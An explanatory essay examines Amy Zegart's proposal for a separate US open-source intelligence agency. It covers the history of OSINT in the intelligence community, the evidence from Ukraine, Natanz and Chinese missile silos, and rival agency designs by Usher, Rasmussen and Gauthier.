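# Amy Zegart's "Open Secrets" and the proposal for a US open-source intelligence agency

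## What is open-source intelligence, and who handled it before 2023?

Amy Zegart's essay *Open Secrets* proposed that the United States create a nineteenth intelligence agency, which would work only with information that is public or for sale. *Foreign Affairs* published the essay online in December 2022 and in print in its January/February 2023 issue. Zegart, a political scientist and senior fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, studies how intelligence organisations fail and why they struggle to change. Her 2007 book *Spying Blind* covered the CIA and the FBI before the 11 September 2001 attacks. In *Spies, Lies, and Algorithms* (2022), she argues that American intelligence must adapt or fail because several new technologies have arrived together.

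"Open Secrets" begins with the war in Ukraine, but the proposal for an open-source intelligence agency predates the war, and the arrangement Zegart wanted to replace is much older than the proposal.

### What counts as open-source intelligence

The US government's current strategy defines open-source intelligence (OSINT) as intelligence "derived exclusively from publicly or commercially available information" and produced to meet a stated need or fill a known gap. Pulju (2024) cites this definition in *Debating How the IC Should Approach Open Source Intelligence*, an account of a discussion among two dozen practitioners. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) uses nearly the same definition.

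Because the definition includes the word "exclusively", a report that combines a purchased satellite image with an intercepted phone call is not OSINT, even if most of it came from the image. The second half of the definition also excludes a folder of downloaded posts that doesn't answer anyone's question.

Open-source intelligence draws on publicly available and commercially available information. Publicly available information is anything anyone can lawfully see or obtain, such as news reports, broadcasts, social media posts and public records. Commercially available information is data anyone can buy, such as satellite images, shipping records or the locations of mobile phones. Randy Nixon, who ran the CIA's open-source unit in 2024, said at the discussion Pulju describes that much of the most useful public material is still in print or on the air. He was objecting to the common association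 of "open source" with social media. Data that is for sale can also be sensitive. Scott (2024), in *Why the U.S. Intelligence Community Needs an OSINT Agency*, quotes a description of data brokers' holdings as covering nearly everyone and being so sensitive that governments could once get such information only through targeted collection, if at all.

An example from China shows how information differs from intelligence. During the Cultural Revolution the Chinese army abolished its insignia, so outsiders could no longer tell soldiers' ranks from a newspaper photograph. Analysts found that they could identify the officers by counting the pockets on their uniforms, a method that Gail Solin described in a CIA journal in 1975 and that Pulju retells. The photograph was public information, but analysts needed knowledge of the Chinese army to conclude from it that a particular man was an officer.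 That conclusion was intelligence, provided that somebody in government needed to know it.

The boundary between OSINT and ordinary internet research, or simply buying data, is unclear, and none of the speakers at the 2024 discussion defined it. Where that boundary falls affects any estimate of what the government spends on OSINT, and it would affect what a new agency controlled.

### Who does what in the intelligence community

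The US intelligence community consists of 18 government organisations that collect and analyse intelligence. The Director of National Intelligence oversees and coordinates them, but most of them belong to other departments, especially the Department of Defense. The largest specialise by method. The National Security Agency intercepts communications, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency works on imagery, and the CIA runs human spies. Insiders call each method an "INT", after abbreviations such as HUMINT for human intelligence and SIGINT for signals intelligence.

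Much of this work is clandestine collection, in which agencies gather information through spies, intercepted communications or other secret means. OSINT is not collected secretly, and it is the only type of intelligence without its own agency.

All-source analysis combines secret and open material into one assessment. At a hearing in April 2004, the 9/11 Commission (2004), the independent panel that investigated the 2001 attacks, listed an all-source analyst's sources: reports from the State Department and foreign security services, human agents, intercepted signals, imagery, and open sources "like foreign newspapers". The commission said the CIA was created in large part to sort through all of this without bias. Open sources have therefore long been an accepted part of finished assessments. The argument has been about who should collect them, how much money to spend on collection, and how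 seriously everyone else takes the result.

Each type of intelligence has a functional manager responsible for it across all the agencies. The CIA director is the manager for open sources, and a CIA unit called the Open Source Enterprise carries out the duties. The director has only limited control over this work, and other agencies tailor their own open-source programmes to their needs, an arrangement officials call "federated". The CIA also leads a National Open Source Committee, through which the agencies share methods, look for gaps and try to coordinate their data purchases. The Defense Intelligence Agency has its own OSINT Integration Center, which, like the CIA unit, produces analysis from open sources alone.

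### From radio monitoring to two commissions

The oldest part of this system began in 1941, when the government started monitoring foreign broadcasts, six years before it created the CIA, which later housed the work. The operation became known as the Foreign Broadcast Information Service. It supplied translated foreign media to the rest of the intelligence community free of charge, and Nixon suspects this is one reason the community came to take it for granted.

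Insiders have differed widely on how much open sources mattered in the Cold War. Pulju cites articles by J.J. Bagnall (1958) and David Moore (1963) on open sources of every kind, from periodicals to émigrés' accounts. By his summary, these sources supplied most of the intelligence on topics such as Soviet military doctrine and weapons programmes. Satellite photography later reduced that dependence. Scott quotes Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a standard textbook on intelligence, as saying that 80 percent of the information the United States needed in the Cold War was secret and 20 percent open. The two claims are not directly comparable, since the first concerns particular military topics and the second everything Washington needed to know, and neither has a stated method. Still, the early articles are a reason to be wary of any account in which open sources became important only with the internet.

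The 2001 attacks, and then the false assessments of Iraq's weapons, each led to a commission that discussed open-source intelligence. People who want an open-source agency tend to say the 9/11 Commission was the first to back the idea. Scott writes that the commission recommended one. Andrew Borene, then a manager at the information company LexisNexis, wrote in The Washington Times (2010) that it had gone "so far as to advocate" one.

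The commission published less detail than that. *How to Do It?*, the thirteenth chapter of its July 2004 report, includes a full-page chart of the intelligence community as the commissioners wanted it. One box reads "Open Source Agency (new)". It stands beside the CIA among the foreign intelligence bodies, which the commissioners meant to put under a deputy who would also head the CIA. The new agency would therefore have been separate from the CIA but still fairly close to its director.

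In the text around the chart, the 9/11 Commission discussed six problems with the intelligence community, from weak powers over money to excessive secrecy, and made formal recommendations about a new national director, the CIA, paramilitary operations and the secrecy of the budget. None of them concerns open sources. Open sources are also missing from the commission's list of six things for the CIA director to emphasise, which includes language training and human spying. The text describes no mission for the new agency and gives no reason to prefer it to a stronger office inside the CIA, so "recommendation" is too strong a word for this.

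The second commission, which investigated the intelligence on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction and reported in 2005, did explain what was wrong. In the passage Scott quotes, it faulted the agencies for lacking any broader programme "to gather and organize the wealth of global information generated each day", much of it online and some only briefly. It proposed something more modest than the box on the chart. According to Borene, one of its top ten recommendations was that the Director of National Intelligence "create an Open Source Directorate in the CIA", which would use the internet and modern processing tools to get far more open material to analysts, collectors and users of intelligence.

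Advocates often mention the two commissions together, and both thought open sources deserved more attention. But they differed on whether open-source work should have its own agency, the point Zegart later made central. One drew a separate agency without arguing for it, while the other argued for more open-source work inside the CIA.

### What the government built instead

Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence in 2004. John Negroponte, the first director, set up an Open Source Center in 2005 as one of his first acts. The centre formally belonged to the director's new office, but it operated inside the CIA, and its core was the old broadcast service. This arrangement was much closer to the 2005 proposal than to the 2004 chart.

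Borene described the centre's work five years on. Its staff translated and analysed foreign material, and an Open Source Academy trained officers from across the community. A secure but unclassified website, OpenSource.gov, gave them commercial research services, including those of LexisNexis. LexisNexis employed Borene, and so stood to gain from the bigger budget he was asking for. But insiders later repeated his main complaint, that open sources had to compete with espionage programmes for money. Jason Barrett, the intelligence community's OSINT executive, told the 2024 discussion that 2010 to 2020 had been a "lost decade" for budgets, and Nixon said that OSINT funding had been falling while the supply of information exploded. Both men run open-source programmes, so they too have an interest in saying this. They also conceded that some of the missing money may be recorded under another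 name, such as data procurement. The unclear definition of OSINT makes spending on it hard to track.

Authority was as unclear as funding. Scott, who represented Australia's Office of National Intelligence in Washington from 2016 to 2020 and favours a separate agency, finds it hard to say how the director's office and the CIA divided the work during the centre's ten years. By his account, the CIA settled the matter in 2015, when it reorganised and created the Open Source Enterprise. The work, which had moved from a CIA service to a national centre in a CIA building, then returned to a CIA unit.

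This was the situation when Zegart wrote. Researchers at the think tank RAND studied it the same year, interviewing several recently departed senior officials, among others. They concluded, in words Scott quotes, that "open-source is not working, it is not getting better".

### The House review of 2026

On 31 August 2026, shortly before the twenty-fifth anniversary of the 9/11 attacks, the House Intelligence Committee released a bipartisan review of what had become of the 9/11 Commission's proposals. The review covered proposals that Congress had adopted and some that it had not, such as transferring the CIA's paramilitary operations to the Defense Department. It did not mention the Open Source Agency. The most likely explanation is that the agency was a box on a chart and never a formal recommendation, so nobody had to account for it.

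The second of the House Intelligence Committee's 20 recommendations concerned open sources. The committee found OSINT underused and underfunded, and called progress "uneven and slow". It asked the Director of National Intelligence to give OSINT a line in each agency's budget, update intelligence community policy, set training standards and create a formal job code for OSINT staff. It also wanted more use of commercial software and better links to classified systems.

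Although OSINT has no job code, the same members reported that 20 percent of the President's Daily Brief, the classified summary that the president receives, comes from OSINT reports. They also reported that more than 60 percent of the brief's articles rely at least partly on Section 702, a surveillance programme aimed at foreigners overseas. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the second includes any article to which the programme contributed something.

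Twenty-two years after the commission drew its chart, the committee was still asking for a job code and a budget line, which established professions already have. It was not asking for an agency. Its members also worried about the size of the intelligence bureaucracy. Witnesses had told them that the Director of National Intelligence's office, a product of the 9/11 Commission, had grown far beyond its intended size.

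### What Zegart inherited and what she added

The proposed agency had appeared on a chart in 2004, and the complaint that open information was being wasted had been in print since 2005. According to Scott, officials had been calling OSINT the intelligence "of first resort" since 2006. Zegart also supported a dedicated open-source agency before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. She pressed for one as a member of a 2020 task force at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and again in an interview with CTC, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, a month before *Spies, Lies, and Algorithms* came out. She told CTC that she had come to the idea reluctantly, since every extra agency makes coordination harder.

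The 9/11 Commission had shown an open-source agency as a box on an organisation chart, without explaining why it should be separate. Zegart's first addition was a reason. She argued that agencies built around secrets will always favour secrets, and compared this to air power, which got too little attention until the Air Force became its own service.

Zegart also defined open source differently from the 2005 commission, which treated it as material that the agencies should gather more of and organise better. She told CTC that this view is wrong. She sees open source as an "ecosystem" of organisations and individuals outside government, such as the investigative group Bellingcat and its volunteers, with their own skills, incentives and weaknesses. An open-source agency's most important job would be to stay in constant contact with them and learn from them, while also producing work of its own.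 A larger broadcast service would not do that, because the job requires people who can spend their days among outsiders. Within weeks of the interview, the invasion of Ukraine gave those outsiders a great deal to analyse.

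## What did Zegart say had changed, and does the evidence support it?

Zegart began "Open Secrets" by describing how, for weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the US government published detailed findings about Russian troop movements and the false-flag attacks Moscow might use as an excuse for war. In this passage, which the Stanford research centre CISAC reproduces, she credited the disclosures with rallying allies behind quick sanctions and making it harder for other countries to side with Russia.

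The rest of her evidence from the war was work done by civilians. Journalists reported on battles using commercial satellite pictures, and the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank, built an interactive map of the conflict from unclassified sources alone. Student volunteers at Stanford compiled reports on atrocities for the United Nations. Zegart concluded from all this that intelligence is no longer just for government spy agencies.

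### The warnings before the invasion

The disclosures were secrets that officials had decided to publish. Zegart's own account implies this when it says they left Putin wondering who in his government American agencies had penetrated. The episode is good evidence that publishing intelligence can work, but much weaker evidence of what open sources can do.

Seven months before the essay appeared, the political scientist Rovner (2022) argued in *Intelligence and War* that secrecy still mattered, in answer to a group of scholars who saw an open-source revolution in Ukraine. He pointed out that anyone could see Russia's build-up, yet people looking at the same facts disagreed about whether Putin was planning a full invasion, a limited incursion or a bluff. France's chief of defence staff said afterwards that his country's services had thought a conquest would cost Russia too much.

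NATO intelligence briefings reportedly changed some of the sceptics' minds just before the war. Rovner infers that the briefings included secret material on Russia's plans, because the outline of the build-up was already known. That seems likely, though he had no access to the briefings.

*I Spy a Problem* (Zegart, 2023), a revised version of the essay published by the Hoover Institution, accepts much of this. Zegart writes that satellite images can reveal new missile silos in China, but not what Chinese leaders intend to do with them. She sees no open-source substitute for a spy in a foreign leader's inner circle or access to an adversary's communications. Rovner agrees about intentions but is more doubtful that open sources have changed the rest of the job. Ukrainian citizens were sending the government thousands of reports of Russian troop movements through an app, and somebody still had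 to judge which were true and get them to the right unit in time.

### Five pressures on spy agencies

The Ukrainian example is part of Zegart's broader argument that new technology has put American intelligence under five kinds of pressure. She calls them the "five mores": more threats, speed, data, customers and competitors.

Zegart argues that threats have changed because geography no longer protects anyone from hackers. China, for example, has stolen technology from American companies through repeated intrusions.

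Zegart's claim about speed is that leaders have less time to decide. President Kennedy had 13 days to study the evidence of Soviet missiles in Cuba, and President Bush had less than 13 hours on 11 September 2001. Zegart suggests that a president today might have 13 minutes or 13 seconds, but she describes no decision that was made that fast. A better example is from December 2016, when Pakistan's defence minister responded to a made-up Israeli threat by publicly reminding Israel that Pakistan also had nuclear weapons.

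Zegart illustrates the volume of data with the example of an American soldier in the Middle East who counted 10,000 intelligence emails in 120 days, or about 83 a day. All of them were classified, so an open-source agency would not have reduced their number.

The new customers need intelligence but can't read classified information. They include the private companies that run most of America's critical infrastructure. In October 2022 three US agencies published a list of the 20 software flaws that Chinese government hackers exploited most, with instructions for defending against them.

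The new competitors include Bellingcat, whose amateur investigators identified the Russian team that tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military officer living in Britain.

More threats and less time would strain the agencies even without commercial satellites. The case for open sources depends much more on the agencies' competitors, and on whether their methods are as good as Zegart believes.

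### What commercial satellites can see

Most satellite pictures are taken by optical cameras, which record reflected sunlight. The sharpness of a picture depends on how much ground each pixel covers. In the best commercial images a pixel is about 30 centimetres wide, so a manhole cover, which Zegart says these satellites can detect, appears as a dot two pixels across. Optical cameras can't see through cloud and are of little use at night.

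Other sensors make up for some of this. Thermal sensors measure heat, so they can detect fires or the warm plume from a nuclear plant's cooling system. Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work in the dark and through cloud, but reading the results takes training. Radio-frequency satellites pick up transmissions, such as a ship's radar, rather than taking pictures. A group of them can locate a signal's source by comparing when the signal reached each satellite.

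A satellite's revisit rate, or how often it can return to the same place, matters as much as the sharpness of its images. One picture of forty trucks in a field doesn't show whether they arrived that morning or have been there for years. Companies now fly constellations of small satellites that can photograph a place several times a day. Zegart compares this to replacing an occasional floodlight with a continuous video.

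Zegart counted more than 5,000 satellites in orbit and cited a forecast that companies and governments would launch 17,000 more within a decade. Her figures need updating, since SpaceX's Starlink network alone has since passed 5,000. But the total was never a good measure of what anyone could see, because it includes satellites like Starlink's, which provide internet connections and don't photograph the ground.

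The spread of high-resolution imaging satellites to more countries is better evidence for her argument. Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, notes that Turkey has a satellite with a resolution of 0.7 metres that passes over the country about every two days. In 2023, Turkey launched another with a resolution of under a metre.

### Placing and dating a video

Allison Puccioni, the former army imagery analyst who led the Stanford volunteers, told Zegart that a video from Ukraine is informative by itself but far more useful when analysts check it against satellite images and other cheap or free information. They can then work out where and when an event took place.

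An analyst usually starts with things in the video that don't move, such as a water tower, a road junction or an unusual roof. Shop signs, accents or the caption may suggest a town. The analyst then searches satellite images of that town for the same objects in the same arrangement. If the tower appears directly behind the left end of the roof, the person filming must have stood on the line through both. A second pair of objects gives another line, and the camera was where the two lines cross.

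Analysts date the video by narrowing the range of times when it could have been filmed. It can't be newer than its first upload. If it shows a crater that is missing from Tuesday's satellite image but present in Wednesday's, the explosion happened between the two passes, and more frequent passes make that gap smaller. Shadows help with the time of day, because the sun's position at a known place and date is easy to calculate.

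These checks can make even an enemy's pictures usable. In May 2026, during the war in the Persian Gulf, The Washington Post reported that attacks on 15 American military sites had damaged at least 228 buildings and pieces of equipment. Kelevitch describes how the Post's reporters found 128 satellite images that Iranian state-affiliated media had published, and checked 109 of them against images from Sentinel-2, a European civil programme. Sentinel-2's sharpest pixels are ten metres wide, which is enough to confirm that a large building has burned down but not that a particular vehicle has been hit.

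### The fire at Natanz

Zegart's most detailed example of civilian detective work is the investigation of a July 2020 fire at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment site. The Iranian government said a small fire had broken out in an industrial shed under construction. It also released a photograph of the damaged building, which outsiders could use as evidence.

Two researchers, David Albright and Fabian Hinz, independently set out to identify the building in the photograph. It matched one visible in satellite images of the site. Albright's institute had already studied that building during its construction and identified it as a plant for assembling centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The damage looked too severe for a small fire, and Zegart writes that an explosion may well have caused it, which raised the possibility of sabotage.

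All this took only hours, and Iranian officials acknowledged within days that the building had been used for centrifuges. The case supports Zegart's claim that outsiders can expose a government's false story quickly. But they were quick because somebody had spent years studying the site and because Iran chose to publish a photograph. The images also couldn't show who or what had caused the damage.

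Nobody had announced that China was building new missile silos. Researchers discovered them in 2021 by searching commercial satellite images of the country's western deserts, where they noticed construction sites in regular grids, many under large domes. Zegart credits the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California with finding more than 200 silos, but the centre's researchers found a field of about 120. The Federation of American Scientists found a second field of about 110 a few weeks later. People without security clearances had found a possible sign of a historic expansion of China's nuclear arsenal. They could not tell how many of the silos held missiles, because a closed silo looks the same from above whether it is full or empty.

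### What machines add

People did the decisive work in both cases. Zegart lists automated analytics and AI among the technologies that let outsiders produce intelligence, but she gives no worked example of AI analysing open sources. Her examples of AI are mostly about deception and weapons, including a faked video of Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to lay down their arms, impersonations of a former US ambassador, and pilotless fighter jets.

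In *Intelligence in the Digital Age*, a review of Zegart's book *Spies, Lies, and Algorithms*, former head of CIA operations Kimber (2024) reports that agencies already used AI for imagery analysis and voice recognition. Kimber also warns that AI can hide where data came from and introduce bias. Losing track of the source is a serious risk for open-source work, because analysts need to trace a claim back to the original video to check it.

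The CIA's main public example is OSIRIS, a tool that its Open Source Enterprise built for the whole intelligence community. It reached what Pulju calls initial operational capability in 2023, after the essay came out. According to Ewbank (2024), in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, AI programs first sort, translate and transcribe open material, much of which people used to process by hand. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, then summarises the results, and analysts can question it through a chatbot. Ewbank, who led digital innovation at the CIA until early 2024, stresses that OSIRIS helps specialists make sense of a mass of material but leaves the judgement to them and does not produce analytic products.

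Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 agencies were using OSIRIS by May 2024. It drew on several companies' models and produced annotated summaries. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, said such models are best treated like a "crazy, drunk friend" because they make things up. In an interview with Fortune (2024) the same week, he called OSIRIS "an absolute home run". The CIA has not published an error rate for OSIRIS, so outsiders can't tell how often its summaries mislead their readers.

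The agencies have continued to adopt AI since then. In mid-2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe said the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology because there isn't one (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). Edwards (2026) reports in *DIA Expands AI, OSINT Efforts for Cyber Intelligence Missions* that the Defense Intelligence Agency has expanded its use of AI and open sources in work on cyber threats. Both accounts show how much the agencies want these tools, but not how accurate the tools are.

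Meanwhile, AI has made some open sources less trustworthy. וולמן (2026), in *לא רק טילים ומטוסים*, an article on the Israeli news site ynet, describes AI-manipulated satellite images and decoy targets in the war between Israel, the United States and Iran. A forged image may fool a reader who sees it alone, but it is less likely to fool someone who compares it with another satellite's picture of the same place, as The Washington Post did with Iran's images.

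### Wrong answers and awkward right ones

Zegart acknowledges the failures of amateur investigators. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, Reddit users pieced together theories from photographs, police radio chatter and other scraps of information. They settled on two suspects, both innocent, and news organisations spread the findings.

In the essay, she blamed incentives, saying that volunteers gain attention by being fast and rarely face consequences for being wrong. That is surely part of the explanation, but the Boston searchers also took on a harder problem than Albright and Hinz did at Natanz. Albright and Hinz were matching a building to a place, and anyone could repeat the comparison. The Reddit users were trying to infer guilt from how strangers in a crowd looked and behaved, and a photograph can show where a man carried a bag but not what was in it.

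Accurate discoveries can cause trouble too. Kennedy helped end the Cuban missile crisis by secretly agreeing to remove American nuclear weapons from Turkey. Zegart suggests that if satellite pictures had been public, he might not have dared to make the deal, for fear of the reaction at home.

### When the source disappears

Zegart wrote that commercial satellites offer "eyes in the sky for anyone who wants them". In 2026 the US government showed that this access depends partly on its consent. Kelevitch explains that the Washington Post had to start from Iranian pictures because American companies had been withholding theirs since April at the government's request.

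Planet Labs, one of the main American suppliers, restored its Middle East imagery in July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). By November the Trump administration was again pressing companies to withhold sharp pictures of conflict zones, according to a New York Times report recounted in Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026). That title gives concealment as the motive, while NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reports that US officials and members of Congress feared Iran was using the pictures to target American military sites. Zegart had anticipated this danger, noting in her essay that Iran used commercial images to watch US forces in Iraq before a 2020 missile attack that wounded more than 100 people.

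Something similar may have happened to Ukraine, whose war was Zegart's main example. In March 2025, news organisations reported that Washington had suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images supplied through the US government.

These restrictions affect people outside government the most. US agencies have their own spy satellites, but the journalists and volunteers whom Zegart wants those agencies to learn from often have no other source of equally sharp images.

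China is closing off other sources. Pulju cites a study by Jonah Victor of diminishing access to information there, and suggests that adversaries may increasingly keep sensitive material offline. Obtaining it would then be more like clandestine collection, with similar risks for the collectors. Pulju also asks, without answering, whether the world might be near "peak OSINT", though most reform proposals assume that the supply will keep growing. Zegart's argument doesn't require endless growth, but a lasting decline in open information about China, the country she worries about most, would weaken it.

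Open-source work can also give away secrets. Starks (2026) reports in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* that in November 2026 the CIA and the office of the Director of National Intelligence discovered that hackers had breached an unclassified system for analysing open sources. A source familiar with the breach told Starks that the exposure was limited and involved nothing classified. But Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress said that an adversary who can see what analysts search for learns what US intelligence agencies are interested in and where their blind spots are. He added that such systems are hard to protect because they have to stay connected to the public internet.

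### How much could open sources cover?

Two officials who have run open-source programmes estimated that open sources could meet most US intelligence requirements, the questions that policymakers and commanders want answered. Jason Barrett, the intelligence community's OSINT executive, put the share at 60 to 70 percent in 2024. Brad Ahlskog, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency's open-source centre, suggested it might be as high as 80 percent. Pulju reports both estimates but gives no method for either, and both officials had a stake in the answer.

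Similar numbers have circulated for decades. David Gries argued in a CIA journal in 1991, before most people had heard of the internet, that open sources already provided 80 percent of analysts' information. His figure described what analysts were reading, whereas Barrett and Ahlskog's described the questions that open sources could answer. An analyst might get most of the background on a country from its newspapers and still depend on one intercepted call to learn whether its army is about to move.

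Even if the percentage were reliable, it would give every question equal weight. In early 2022, open sources could answer many questions about the Russian army, including where its units were and what equipment they had brought. Whether Putin would order them to attack would count as only one question, though it mattered more than all the others combined.

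## Why did she want a separate agency, and would one solve the problem?

Zegart accepts that some questions, such as whether Putin would attack, call for spies. But she argues that intelligence agencies make poor use of open-source information because of the way they work.

### Why she expects reform from within to fail

Zegart wants a separate agency because she thinks agencies built around secrets favour secrets. When a secret programme and an open-source one compete for money or staff, she expects the open-source one to lose. She had already recommended a separate agency in 2019, in an article with former acting CIA director Michael Morell. Favere (2024), in *Debating Open Source*, quotes their warning that open-source work would never get the focus and funding it needs inside the CIA "or any other existing agency".

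The director of an agency has the power to defend a budget, recruit specialists and argue with other directors. Zegart points out that open-source intelligence has nobody in that position. Improvements therefore depend on people with other priorities and happen piecemeal.

Practitioners describe much the same thing. In June 2024 the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence held a roundtable where four speakers each argued for a different way of organising open-source work. According to Pulju, one participant said that colleagues treat open-source officers as second-class citizens and belittle their work as clipping newspapers. Another said that the templates analysts use to list their sources, including in the President's Daily Brief, encourage them to name only a few and favour reports that an agency has formally issued. An analyst who relied on forty web pages and one intercepted call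 might cite only the call, so anyone who later counted the citations would underestimate how much the web pages contributed.

The speakers also agreed that the CIA director has too many other duties to be the champion that open-source work needs.

### What the agency would do

Zegart wants the nineteenth agency to search unclassified data and work out what it means. Because the material isn't secret, scientists and engineers could start work at once instead of waiting months or years for a security clearance. The agency would open offices in places like Austin, San Francisco and Seattle, where engineers already live, so they could move in and out of government more easily. It would try out new tools on unclassified material and pass the good ones to the secret agencies. It would also hand some work to responsible outside groups, which would free intelligence officers for jobs only they can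 do.

Some of this doesn't strictly require a new agency, since the CIA could create jobs that need no clearance. But when Chris Rasmussen, who led an unclassified reporting project at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, searched the government's job listings, he found no intelligence agency offering remote staff posts that required only a basic background check (*Establishing an Independent Open Source Agency Without Security Clearances*, The Cipher Brief). The lack of such jobs supports Zegart's claim about the agencies' habits.

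The evidence on technology is less favourable to her. She predicted that a culture of secrecy would continue to stifle the adoption of commercial tools, yet within a year of her essay the CIA's open-source unit gave analysts a generative AI tool, OSIRIS. This shows that a unit inside the CIA can sometimes move quickly, but one tool doesn't refute her prediction, and in 2026 the House Intelligence Committee was still asking for more use of commercial software.

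Zegart repeated the proposal several times after "Open Secrets". She told the House Intelligence Committee in her February 2023 *Opening Statement for the Record* that recruiting was also at fault, because it was designed "to weed when it should be designed to woo". She wanted hiring to take weeks or months, not years. She also wanted the agency to develop ethical standards and working methods with outside investigators.

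That September she made the case again in *The Future of Intelligence* (2023), a collection of essays by Immerman, Betts and colleagues. Richard Immerman, a historian and former intelligence official, predicted in his introduction that many in the intelligence community would push back. Another contributor, Thomas Fingar, who once oversaw analysis for the Director of National Intelligence, called his essay "Evolution, Not Revolution" and warned against exaggerating how much technology would change intelligence work.

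By April 2024 Zegart was a senior adviser to the group that produced *Intelligence Innovation* (2024), by Usher, Kurata and colleagues. They recommended starting with a public-private partnership while the government worked towards a dedicated open-source body. This was a more gradual route than the one she had proposed to Congress, though as an adviser she may not have endorsed every recommendation.

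### Would more money be enough?

In her Hoover chapter, Zegart tries to rule out a lack of money as the main problem. She estimates that US intelligence spending rose 49 percent between 2001 and 2022, from $60.4 billion to $89.8 billion in 2022 dollars. The agencies still struggled to adapt to new technology. They had also failed to adapt to terrorism in the 1990s, after budget cuts of about 20 percent. Since the agencies had trouble adapting both when budgets fell and when they rose, she concludes that the deeper cause lies in their structures, cultures and career incentives.

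Zegart's budget totals, however, cover everything from spy satellites to salaries, and she warns that the published figures don't show how much goes to each agency or activity. Jason Barrett and Randy Nixon, the officials who told the roundtable about a "lost decade" and falling open-source budgets, were describing much of the same period. If they were right, open-source work didn't share in the 49 percent rise, so the rise isn't evidence that more money would have failed to improve it.

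Staffing figures support the same conclusion. The intelligence community had ten times as many imagery analysts as open-source analysts, according to William Usher and Kristin Wood's 2023 Cipher Brief article, *The Intelligence Community Can Tackle Open Source Data in a Hyper-Connected World*.

Zegart could reply that her theory predicts a shrinking open-source budget even as the total budget grows. That is fair, but it makes money part of the problem again. A new agency would bring independence and a large budget at once, so even if it did well, it would be hard to tell which had made the difference.

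Her better evidence comes from before 9/11. In January 2000 the CIA watched an al-Qaeda meeting in Malaysia. It learned the full name and passport number of one man there, Khalid al-Mihdhar, and that he had a US visa. By March it knew that another, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had entered the United States. Between 50 and 60 CIA officials had access to this information. For about a year and a half, none of them put the men on the State Department's watchlist or told the FBI. Both men took part in the attack on the Pentagon.

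Zegart explains that the CIA had never routinely watchlisted suspected terrorists. It had no formal training or clear process for doing so, and it did not see the task as a priority. A bigger budget would probably not have changed that.

### From "organisation matters" to "create an agency"

The watchlisting case is convincing evidence that organisation matters, but weaker evidence for a new agency, because training and a clear procedure might have fixed the problem inside the CIA. The information also failed to pass between two agencies, and a nineteenth agency would create more boundaries where that could happen.

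Zegart credits two bodies created after 9/11, the National Counterterrorism Center and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, with helping to prevent another catastrophic attack. But the government set those up to bring the agencies' work together, while an open-source agency would take one kind of work out of the existing agencies and do it separately.

Usher and colleagues find closer precedents in the agencies that Washington created around particular methods, including the National Security Agency for intercepted communications in 1952 and the National Reconnaissance Office for spy satellites in 1961. In 1996 Washington merged imagery and mapping offices into what is now the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. So a separate agency is a normal American response when a method becomes important. The list can't show whether stronger offices inside existing agencies would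 have done as well.

To complete her argument, Zegart would need to show that only a separate agency could supply the missing budget, hiring power and senior voice. The Open Source Center of 2005 to 2015 is only a partial test because it operated inside the CIA. At the roundtable, Emily Harding suggested promoting the CIA's open-source unit so that its chief would report directly to the CIA director, but no one has tried this.

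### Usher's plan

*The Case for Creating an Open-Source Intelligence Agency* (Usher, 2024) contains the fullest design for an agency. Usher spent 32 years at the CIA before joining the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit working on technology and national security. The roundtable's organisers asked him to argue for an agency, so his article is advocacy. Pulju notes that Usher also favours a consortium with the private sector, which could be tied to the agency.

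In Usher's plan, the agency's director would report to the Director of National Intelligence and take over the CIA director's role as functional manager for open sources. Congress would give the agency its own budget. Its main power would be to approve, change or block any intelligence agency's purchase of commercial data, and it would deal with the sellers on the agencies' behalf. It would also vet sellers, keep a catalogue of approved datasets and teach open-source methods to the rest of the intelligence community. Pulju reports Usher's estimate that the agency would need 2,000 to 3,000 people, some of them from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and puts the budget above $1 billion.

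At first the agency would supply data but not write assessments. Usher compares it to the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites but leaves other agencies to interpret the pictures. He wants to avoid duplicating existing analysis or starting a fight over who gets to inform policymakers. Later, the agency could analyse subjects that suit open sources, such as economic trends.

Zegart's agency would interpret the data as well as collect it, and her design and Usher's seem meant for different readers. Usher says that in his experience customers rarely ask for unclassified assessments and just want the best analysis from whatever sources exist. That may be true of senior officials, but the voters and company executives whom Zegart counts among the new customers can't read the classified version. Usher's agency would share some material with them, but at first few judgements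 of its own.

Usher's plan would also leave the final assessment with the analysts whose habits Zegart blames for the problem. In *How the Intelligence Community Has Held Back Open-Source Intelligence*, Rasmussen (2024) objects to reforms that treat open sources mainly as something to collect, because such reforms reduce open-source work to a supplement to classified analysis. Usher's agency would be open to that criticism in its early years.

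### Two plans for an agency outside the intelligence community

Rasmussen thinks an open-source agency inside the intelligence community would be a serious mistake. In The Cipher Brief, he argues that once a job requires a clearance, protecting secrets shapes everything around it, from the computers and contracts to the cafeteria. The agency he proposes would use ordinary government background checks. Congress would limit clearances to a handful of liaison officers, who would present the agency's work at classified meetings. The staff would protect sensitive methods much as a company protects trade secrets, labeling them "trade protected" and keeping them on secure but unclassified networks.

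Gauthier (2025), in *A Standalone OSINT Agency for Stronger National Security*, also wants to avoid clearances on principle. Gauthier, who used to direct commercial operations at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, would begin with $100 million and 100 civilian staff, with a quarter of each coming from existing programmes. The agency could start as a White House task force, and its head would have a seat on the National Security Council to give it equal standing with the Director of National Intelligence.

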